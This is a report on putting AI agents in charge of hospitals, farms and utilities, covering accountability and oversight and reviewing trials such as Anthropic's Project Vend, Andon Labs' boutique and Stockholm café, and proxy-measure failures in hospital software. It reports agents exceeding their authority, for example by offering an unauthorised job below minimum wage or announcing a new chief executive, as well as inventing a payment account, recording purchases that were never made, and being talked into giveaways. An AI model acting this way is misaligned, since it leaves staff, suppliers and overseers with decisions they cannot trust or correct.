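# Putting AI systems in charge of hospitals, farms and utilities: oversight, accountability and liability

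## What it means to put an AI system in charge of an institution

An institution such as a hospital, farm, waterworks or power company puts an AI system in charge when it lets the system make and carry out day-to-day management decisions without a person acting on each one. These decisions include which patient gets the free bed, who covers the night shift, when to irrigate, how much chlorine to buy and which bill to pay first. People have always made them, lately with a lot of help from software. A system that takes over this role is an AI manager. With current technology, it would be an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions through tools such as email, databases, payments or control systems.

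This report covers institutions that the public relies on, whoever owns them. A private water company can leave a town without water as easily as a municipal one. Farms are included because a lapse in management can quickly cause harm, even though most are private businesses and a shopper can buy another farm's milk. A shop can close for a week and lose a week's sales, but a dairy herd needs feed, water and milking every day, much as an intensive care ward needs nurses around the clock. A region's food supply depends on many farms meeting these needs at the same time.

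### Advice, single tasks and management

Much of what hospitals and farms call AI only advises people. Children's Mercy, a hospital in Kansas City, uses a model to forecast patient volume over two weeks, and says it is up to 98 per cent accurate (KCUR, *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals*, 2026). Staff still call in nurses and move patients themselves. *Artificial intelligence becomes farmers' 'engineer'* (Davut and Ozturhan, 2026) describes an American dairy farmer who uses a system of several cooperating AI agents to work out how heat and humidity reduce his cows' feed intake. The system sends him a daily summary, which he can use in running the farm.

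Other software carries out one task. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a robot that moves empty hospital beds, and TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* describes a sprayer that uses a camera to find weeds and sprays only where it finds them. These machines operate without step-by-step approval, but someone else decides that the bed should move or the field needs spraying.

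An AI manager allocates an institution's resources. It decides which ward gets a bed, which field gets water, and whether this month's money goes on agency nurses or a new pump. Giving resources to one use takes them from another, so even a good decision can leave someone worse off, and that person may want to know why.

The sophistication of a system's software is a poor guide to which of these roles it has. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by their technology into five classes, from hand-written rules to agentic systems that pursue goals and act on their surroundings. It distinguishes this from an older classification based on whether AI suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. The two classifications do not correspond. Some American states run hand-coded benefits platforms that apply policy to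 claimants while caseworkers often look only at samples of the output, whereas the dairy farmer's far newer agents only write him a note. The technology still matters for supervision. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that supervising an agentic system means judging whether the guardrails suit a process that keeps running, rather than whether one output was correct.

In a hypothetical hospital with 400 beds, an AI manager makes 1,200 routine decisions a day about beds, staff rotas and purchasing, an average of fifty an hour. This figure is plausible, since Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026), a vendor's announcement, refers to "thousands of small decisions a day" in a hospital. Doctors and nurses still decide on treatment. Two duty managers on eight-hour shifts supervise the AI manager. The hospital trust is the operating body, the organisation that uses the AI manager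 (EU law calls it the "deployer"). The company that built and sells the system is the provider.

### Who decides, who explains and who pays

When the invented hospital's trust lets software fill its beds, it delegates, which means giving another the power to decide and act on its behalf within stated limits. It hands over authority, the right to make decisions that others then follow. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) treats all automation of decisions as delegation. In the ideal case it describes, every task the machine performs serves the goal of the person who delegated it, as she intended, and she remains fully responsible for the result. Loi and Spielkamp think real cases seldom come close to this ideal.

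Accountability is harder to define, because people use the word for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, Mark Bovens gave it a narrow meaning that an outsider can check. He defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The invented hospital's trust is accountable to a health inspectorate if it must tell the inspectors how it allocates beds, and they can ask why the oldest patients waited longest and condemn a poor answer. The consequences need not be formal, and another body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's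 findings can put pressure on the minister.

This definition excludes transparency and control in the general sense, which institutions often offer in place of accountability. A public web page of waiting times, or a complete log of everything the AI manager did, makes nobody accountable until a particular forum examines it and can demand reasons. Budgets and orders can direct conduct without anyone having to justify it.

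In Bovens's account of accountability, the actors are people or organisations. In his political example, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain. An AI manager added at the bottom could supply records, and perhaps answer questions about them fluently, but no inspectorate could fine it or end its career. Accountability therefore has to start one link higher, with a person or body that can be penalised.

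Answerability is the duty to explain oneself and respond to those harmed, whether or not one was at fault. Some writers use the word more loosely. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, for instance, uses it for giving reasons, the first step in an accountability relationship. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that answerability should hold regardless of fault, because someone who set an AI agent to work had the chance to take precautions and so must justify the arrangements when harm follows. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system in use.

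An example from Loi and Spielkamp shows how authority and oversight can exist without accountability. A personnel officer in a public body ranks job applicants with software. Her managers press her to use it for every vacancy and give her little time and poor training, so she does not know that it is unreliable for the post she is filling. On paper, she has authority over the ranking and oversees the tool. When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, she answers honestly that the software seemed the fairest way to rank people in the time she had. This answer is inadequate because she cannot say why the software put anyone where it did. Her managers contributed at least as much to the result, yet they owe the applicant no explanation. If the public body then punishes the officer, it does so without getting a proper account from anyone. If the applicant also sued, which does not happen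 in the original example, the public body might pay compensation, but the applicant would still not know the reasons for the ranking.

A duty manager at the invented hospital could end up in the officer's position. *AI Agents Under EU Law (2026)* cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Philosophers also worry about the opposite outcome, a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

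### Where a person can stand

People who oversee AI systems are described as "in" or "on" the loop, terms that confuse most people. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace these terms with a causal test based on whether the decision would still take effect if the person did nothing.

If a decision would not go ahead without a person's action, the person's job is to approve each decision. Baum and Laux call this a gate. When the invented hospital's AI manager proposes moving a patient to another ward, the patient stays where they are until a duty manager approves. If the decision would go ahead anyway, the person monitors and intervenes, and works as a switch. An old scale of automation levels places these arrangements next to each other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. The duty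 manager's screen might look almost the same under both, but if the duty manager leaves the desk for twenty minutes, transfers stop under the first arrangement and continue unsupervised under the second.

Monitoring need not be live. A manager who reads yesterday's log is also monitoring, though she can only correct tomorrow's decisions.

A person can also set limits beforehand. The operating body writes a mandate that states the AI manager's aims, limits and escalation conditions, which are the circumstances in which it must stop and pass the decision to a person. Nobody at the invented hospital then needs to look at an ordinary saline order, because someone has already decided what the AI manager may buy, from whom and up to what sum. Baum and Laux count this as a continuing form of human involvement only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, since a limit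 that nobody can revise is just part of the design.

One person may hold all three positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm a lane change, picks a route that the driver may override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* found that programmers who work with AI agents mix methods in a similar way, configuring agents to guard against expected mistakes, revising plans with them before work begins, watching them run and reviewing the results. These findings come from software development and may not apply to hospitals, which cannot redo a night of care the way a programmer reruns a test.

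Baum and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve every decision destroys the autonomy that was the reason for delegating, while monitoring only the overall pattern reveals problems too late. They imagine a professor whose AI secretary declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason. By the end of the week it has turned away mostly students, whom she feels most obliged to see, and she could not have noticed this from any single refusal. They propose stating such commitments in advance, with conditions for referring decisions back to a person, as a supplement to human intervention. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work (2026)*, an approval step provides no oversight when people approve as a matter of routine.

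### Reasons for handing over, and reasons against

Institutions most readily explain their use of AI by saying they cannot find enough people. KCUR cites an Association of American Medical Colleges projection that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and a medical information officer at Saint Luke's Hospital in Kansas City says the hospital struggles to retain everyone from doctors to front-desk staff. Farmers report labour shortages too.

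Speed also matters. Kreutzer (2026), a manager at the tractor maker John Deere, points in *The rise of the autonomous farm* to the short spells of weather in which field work has to be done. In hospitals, IO+'s *Health Force raises €4.2 million for AI in hospitals* (2026) reports that administrative processes that once took weeks take a day with one start-up's agents, though this is a funding announcement and the claim has not been independently checked. AI systems can also work through the night. TechTarget describes an Illinois farm that lets its tractor run on its own until morning, and an AI manager could notice at 3 a.m. that a ward was filling up. A fair comparison would be with the tired person who now does that job with a spreadsheet and a telephone, since few hospitals have a committee available to deliberate at that hour.

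A shortage of doctors is a good reason to relieve them of paperwork, but it does not show that software should decide who gets a bed. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* points out that people struggle to oversee or override agents that work faster and on a larger scale than they can follow, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. Oversight also costs money and reduces the benefit of autonomy, so an operating body that leaves out the cost of supervisors will overestimate its savings.

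It is also not well understood how competent these systems are at the work. Rystrøm and colleagues find no evaluation that accurately measures what agentic systems can do in public administration, and the systems' abilities are uneven enough that it is hard to predict which tasks they will get wrong. A new human manager learns what the institution cares about through training and conversation, and a superior can ask whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the operating body has to write down much that it could leave unsaid with a human manager.

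The last objection would stand even if the AI manager performed well. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a government that buys a company's software to decide public matters. The software applies sounder principles than the government would and leaves the community better off. But on the democratic theory they discuss, a government's duty to account to the governed is essential to self-government. A public hospital that could no longer explain how it allocated beds would then weaken self-government, even if everyone waited less. The objection is much weaker for a private farm.

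### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

No hospital or utility appears to have handed its whole management to an AI system by late 2026, and the most ambitious-sounding plans are narrower than their names suggest. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi intends to become an "autonomous hospital" by 2030, but according to WAM's *Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi charts course towards autonomous hospital by 2030* (2026), the plan covers documentation, coding, scheduling and logistics. Staff will approve what goes into medical records, and clinicians will keep making the clinical decisions. Israel's Sheba Medical Center is building what KFF's *Building the AI Hospital* (2026) says could be the first fully AI-based hospital, also by 2030, and there a physician signs off on every recommendation. John Deere aims to have a fully autonomous production cycle for corn and soybeans by the same year. Agents already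 do more modest work in hospitals. Health Force, the start-up in IO+'s report, says its agents handle more than 200,000 patient cases a year for Italian hospital groups, largely insurance administration, and complete three in four without a person. In government, Rystrøm and colleagues describe agentic systems as "still in their infancy" and cite an early example, an Estonian chatbot that is being given the ability to query state databases. Direct evidence of what an AI system does when it controls the budget or runs the daily work comes from a small number of trials and partial deployments.

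## What happened when AI systems were given shops, farms and hospital work to run

The fullest record of AI systems spending real money and directing real staff comes from shops. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique and a café. The company makes its money by testing AI companies' models on real-world tasks, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Running a boutique is very different from running a waterworks, but these agents did act as managers, choosing suppliers, setting prices and drawing up rotas. Journalists and customers could see some of what went wrong.

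### A vending machine with a budget

In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it answered customers' messages on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so its emails never reached a real supplier.

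The agent quickly found suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was a poor trader and the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them below cost. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. Someone pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

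At the end of March the agent also made up a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after recording in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Anthropic does not know what caused this, and concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

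Limited memory caused some of the agent's problems. The shop's full history would not fit in the language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. So the agent kept notes, for example on its cash balance, and looked them up later. When making later decisions, it could overlook anything it had not written down or looked up. Both of Andon's later shops had the same weakness.

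Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The business expanded to vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, which in Baum and Laux's terms made people a gate on spending.

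Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them, and it began to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. A second AI agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes these problems to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. Any operating body that plans to have one AI system supervise another could face the same problem.

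People still had to intervene. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shop agent offered an employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the people running the trial had to take back control.

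Anthropic also lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters and invited them to test it. According to Accounting Today, the reporters got it to give away a PlayStation and order a live fish. Some Anthropic employees had already been trying to trick it for fun. An ordinary shop has fewer customers trying to trick the system, but a hospital supplier that wanted to pad its invoices would have a stronger motive.

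In June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he doubted humans could do much better than the company's AI-run vending machines (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An Andon agent did less well when about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters asked it to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that claimed to make a request official, so it was harder to fool than the 2025 shopkeeper. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Managing a hospital is much closer to handling a hundred tasks in parallel than a single one, and Petersson conceded that the agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred.

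### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave the agent running its boutique far more freedom. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits, gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna watches the shop through security cameras and gives instructions on Slack, while the attendants greet customers and restock shelves.

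*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written in the voice of the agent, Luna, appeared thirteen days after the opening. According to the post, Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the rota. It consulted a "Board" when a tool broke or a strategic question was unclear. Readers on a technology forum had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI's, and the post included examples in response. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when the agent has memory lapses.

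Luna's mistakes were mostly in purchasing and staffing. It ordered far too many kinds of scented candle. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff lavatory and put them on sale in the shop, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report that draws on the New York Times. The same report says scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Accounting Today, which carried Bloomberg's account, describes a milder episode, possibly the same one, in which Luna decided to leave a busy weekend unstaffed but reversed the decision after talking to the employees, who objected.

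Andon Labs, not the AI agent Luna, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Its staff step in on matters such as how much to pay someone when Luna suddenly cancels a shift. Luna does influence wages, though. It offered one attendant $21 an hour, and he bargained it up to $24.

In August the shop dismissed an employee for the first time. Stan (2026) describes what led to this in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop sometimes stayed shut for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Eventually Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and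 carried it out, although many headlines said the AI had fired a human.

Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The delay came from a lost document rather than patience. The agent was no more careful after it acted. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that it quickly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

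The shop's one goal was to make a profit, but it was about $13,000 down in its early weeks, and Stan found in August that it still had not made one. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called Luna "reportedly profitable" in April, but that conflicts with Bloomberg's figure and Stan's later report. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which its makers thought unlikely.

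The agent is not to blame for all of this. By the agent's estimate, the shop needs sales of about $500 a day to cover its monthly costs, and rent comes to roughly $250 a day. Andon Labs chose to sign the lease. A human manager given the same premises and no established customers might well have lost money too.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon's café opened in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona. Early reports disagreed about which model it uses, but Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* identifies it as Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, applied for permits to handle food and put tables outside, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas make and serve the coffee. According to Business Today, the agent becomes active about every half hour, goes through its tasks and emails, makes decisions and goes dormant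 again. That is fast enough for ordering café supplies, but at the invented hospital, which averages fifty routine decisions an hour, about 25 would pile up between cycles.

The AI running Andon's cafe in Stockholm handled the paperwork for setting up the business better than the daily ordering. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The staff displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, along with some of the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves it had ordered. These details come from Andon's own account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

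The agent also had trouble ordering bread. On some days it ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's staff, attributed the ordering problems to the context window. Once an old order drops out of it, the agent loses track of having placed that order. A stock-control program from the 1990s would have avoided this mistake because it keeps a running count.

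People outside the business also had to deal with the agent's errors. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision. When it made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison, a software developer, thinks this is unethical. The baristas knew they were working for an AI, but the suppliers and police officers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. He argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders. An AI manager at a water company would write to far more people than one at a café, and most of them could not switch to another provider.

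The agent also often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had nonetheless passed an inspection by the labour authorities.

By May the café had taken about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blamed needless supplies for the spending, but Republic World reports that much of it went on one-time setup costs. Setup costs were a less convincing explanation by November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the AI model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, leaving nothing for coffee beans or other costs. Some of the shortage of customers may have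 had little to do with management, since a visitor in April walked past the poorly marked entrance twice.

### Greenhouses with human rivals

None of the shops had a matching shop run by people for comparison, but greenhouse contests at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, which began years before the present generation of AI agents, tested teams using AI against human growers. In the first, in 2018, international teams used AI to grow cucumbers remotely for about four months. Each team controlled the heating, lighting, irrigation and carbon dioxide in its own compartment, while experienced Dutch growers ran another compartment in the ordinary way. The winning team, led by Microsoft researchers, made a higher net profit than the growers. In a second contest, with cherry tomatoes, the winning team also made a higher net profit than the growers.

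This is better evidence of skill than anything from the shops, because both sides had the same crop, building and season. But the systems had much narrower powers. They adjusted a climate that sensors could measure minute by minute, while people pruned and picked the plants. Each system also had a team of specialists who could change its settings during the season. The software didn't have to hire pickers, deal with late deliveries or respond to customers pressing for discounts. A good result in such a contest supports giving software control of a greenhouse's climate, but is little evidence of how well it would run a whole farm.

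### Hospitals, simulated and real

In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing described Agent Hospital, a simulation in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. The doctors keep a record of their successes and failures and draw on it in later cases. After thousands of cases, they correctly answered about 93 per cent of a set of medical exam questions on respiratory disease.

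That result concerns only the diagnosis of simulated patients with simulated illnesses. The simulation leaves out problems such as two nurses calling in sick on the same night or a patient refusing to be moved. The study contains no evidence on beds, rotas or purchasing, which the AI manager at the invented hospital handles.

Real hospitals have given agents mostly paperwork. Health Force, a company raising money, claims that its agents finish three in four of their Italian cases without a person. That figure includes any insurance cases the agents closed wrongly, so a hospital that wants to know whether the work is good would have to check a sample of closed cases itself. Errors in this kind of work are usually reversible, since an insurer can reopen a claim, but a patient's overnight wait for a bed cannot be undone.

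### A cooling plant under AI control

Google's data-centre cooling, which resembles a utility, is a well-documented case of direct AI control. A data centre needs constant cooling or its computers fail. From 2016, an AI system built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort. In 2018, DeepMind reported that the system was controlling the equipment directly.

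Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards combinations that would break safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, then chooses the most efficient of the rest. The plant's ordinary control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The company reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent compared with the plant's earlier performance.

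Better engineering explains only part of the difference between the cooling system and the café. The cooling system has one measurable aim and a fixed set of actions, and an independent controller can check whether a setting is within limits. No such controller exists for an order of eggs, because an order that is wrong for a café without a stove is valid for a kitchen that has one. Google also owned the plant, built the AI and employed the operators, so it didn't need an outside provider to explain a fault. A town's water company that bought its system from a supplier would find it harder to get an explanation.

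### Carrying the results over to public institutions

The shop trials don't show whether a person would have done better. The vending business improved between its two phases, but Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, and its employees grew tired of pestering the agent for deals, so there is no way to tell how much each of these contributed to the improvement.

Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. The invented hospital could do this cheaply by having the AI manager allocate beds on paper for a month while staff allocated the real ones, and the trust could compare the two each morning. A shadow run would have exposed the problem with the eggs but not the discounts, because the agent gave those to people who had found that it would give in, and people don't bargain with a manager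 whose decisions have no effect.

The stakes were also low. The worst reported outcomes were a shop that closed for some days, a few irritated suppliers, and wasted money that Andon Labs had set aside for an experiment. A boutique that closes because of a bad rota loses some sales, but the same error in an intensive care unit could kill someone within hours. A hospital may therefore be unable to tolerate an error rate that does little harm in a café.

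The error rate is hard to estimate because the published accounts do not give the number of corrections people made or the hours they took. Baristas spotted the eggs, shop assistants argued about the weekend, a colleague happened to know the law on onions, and Andon's staff pointed Luna back to its attendance policy. Without both numbers, an operating body cannot tell a competent AI manager from a poor one with attentive staff, or work out what supervision will cost. Lichtenberg's article presents Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers, yet two months later people at Andon reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

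Much of this evidence comes from the companies with the most to gain. Anthropic and Andon Labs deserve credit for publishing embarrassing details, but they also chose which ones to publish. Petersson's estimate that AI could be running health care in about five years is a guess, and he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Anthropic has since replaced all the model versions that ran the vending machines and the boutique with newer ones, and Andon's founders said when the shop opened that they expected to give it better models as they appeared. Some of the failures from 2025 may therefore be out of date. Selling below cost had largely stopped by the second phase, after a change of model and the addition of a display showing what each item had cost. Forgetting has persisted across several models from two companies. It affected the vending agent in 2025, the café's orders in the spring of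 2026 and the boutique's attendance policy that summer.

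## How an AI-run hospital, farm or utility can fail

Most mistakes in the shop trials were easy to see. Baristas could count the tins of tomatoes, for example. Failures in a hospital, farm or utility can be much harder to spot. An AI manager could do well on the wrong measure, repeat one error across hundreds of decisions, or act on records that don't match what is happening on the ward. It could also exceed its authority, or share a fault with the AI systems at every other institution that uses the same provider. There is no wholly AI-run hospital or utility to study, so the evidence comes from prediction models that advised staff, ordinary hospital software, and AI agents in tests and office work.

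### A good score on the wrong measure

An operating body that wants the sickest patients treated first has to tell an AI manager how to measure that. The body will usually pick something its computers already record, and the AI manager may then improve that number without getting the sickest patients treated sooner. Suppose the invented hospital's trust asks for a shorter average wait for a bed. The AI manager could shorten the average by favouring patients who are easy to place, which would leave someone who needs an isolation room and a specialist nurse waiting longer.

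A similar failure occurred in software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3 per cent of risk scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the Black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

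The manufacturer had designed the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. The algorithm did not use race, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes reduced the care Black patients received. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

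Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they kept the data and training method but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the bias, measured as Black patients' excess chronic conditions at a given score, by 84 per cent. The change was an experiment on existing data, and they hoped to include it in a future version of the product.

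An early sign of this failure is that a second measure of the same purpose moves in the opposite direction from the first. In the American case, costs looked fine, but blood pressure and blood sugar readings showed the gap. The trust running the invented hospital could therefore track a measure it has not asked the AI manager to improve, such as the longest waits, and break it down by patient group.

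Human-run institutions also rely on misleading numbers. *Are We Truly Addressing the Elective Surgery Backlog?* found that poor coding at one British hospital made the average wait for planned orthopaedic surgery look 27 days shorter than it was. A human bed manager can at least set a target aside when a patient is obviously getting worse, but the doctors' small corrections in the American case suggest a trust shouldn't count on staff doing this often.

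### One error in hundreds of decisions

If the invented hospital's AI manager gets 0.5 per cent of its 1,200 daily decisions wrong for unrelated reasons, it makes six wrong decisions a day, scattered around the building. Now suppose it misreads one discharge rule and treats a bed as free once a doctor has approved the patient's departure, although the patient is still waiting for medicines and a lift home. If that rule affects 20 per cent of decisions and all of them are wrong, the hospital has 240 wrong decisions in a day. These errors also make each other worse. A new patient arrives for an occupied bed, cleaners go to the wrong room, and the night rota has too few nurses for the people still on the ward.

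Repeated errors are easier to find by sampling. If the trust checked 20 random decisions a day, each day's sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the scattered errors, but a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the repeated ones. A single correction would then fix all the repeated errors. But this works only if the checker recognises the decision as wrong, and a checker who misreads the rule in the same way as the system will not.

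One hospital's electronic record system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, was supposed to alert a patient's primary care doctor when a screening test for bowel cancer came back positive. According to *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, a wrong setting left that doctor off the alert whenever somebody else had ordered the test. The researchers thought this was a major reason why many positive results had no recorded follow-up. They corrected the setting in November 2008 but could not find out when or how the error had begun, so it is hard to know how many earlier patients it affected.

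Several errors with the same cause in a small sample are a warning, even if the overall error rate is low. *Three layers and two revelations* describes a check of 904 breast-screening visits in a research database, which found only seven errors, a rate below 1 per cent. In four of them, staff had entered the code for a normal mammogram even though they had decided to call the woman back. The researchers searched for that pattern and found 82 recalls that the database had missed, including those four. A trust that looked only at the error rate might not have searched for the others.

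Twenty human bed managers would probably misread a discharge rule in different ways, and one of them might call to ask what it meant. Their inconsistency is unfair to some patients, but it limits the damage from any one misunderstanding. That limit is lost when the managers all follow the same mistaken memo or, as with the cancer alerts, depend on the same software.

### Decisions based on false or missing data

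An AI manager relies on records and sensors that can be out of date or wrong. If nurses update the bed list only at the end of a shift, the AI may allocate beds using information that is eight hours old. At a waterworks, a stuck chlorine sensor could keep showing a normal reading while the actual dose drifted.

The best-studied example in hospitals is a set of models that predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk and alerts staff, who decide what to do.

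Researchers often score such models by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen patient with the condition as higher risk than one without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering more than 920,000 patients and found a score of 0.65. In one of those studies, scores at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In another, at the University of Michigan, the model caught a third of sepsis cases at the alert threshold studied, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

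Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. The model could therefore score well by detecting suspicions that staff had already acted on.

The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, can be adjusted to each hospital's past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60 per cent of cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so the same score meant different things across sites. Staff also had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

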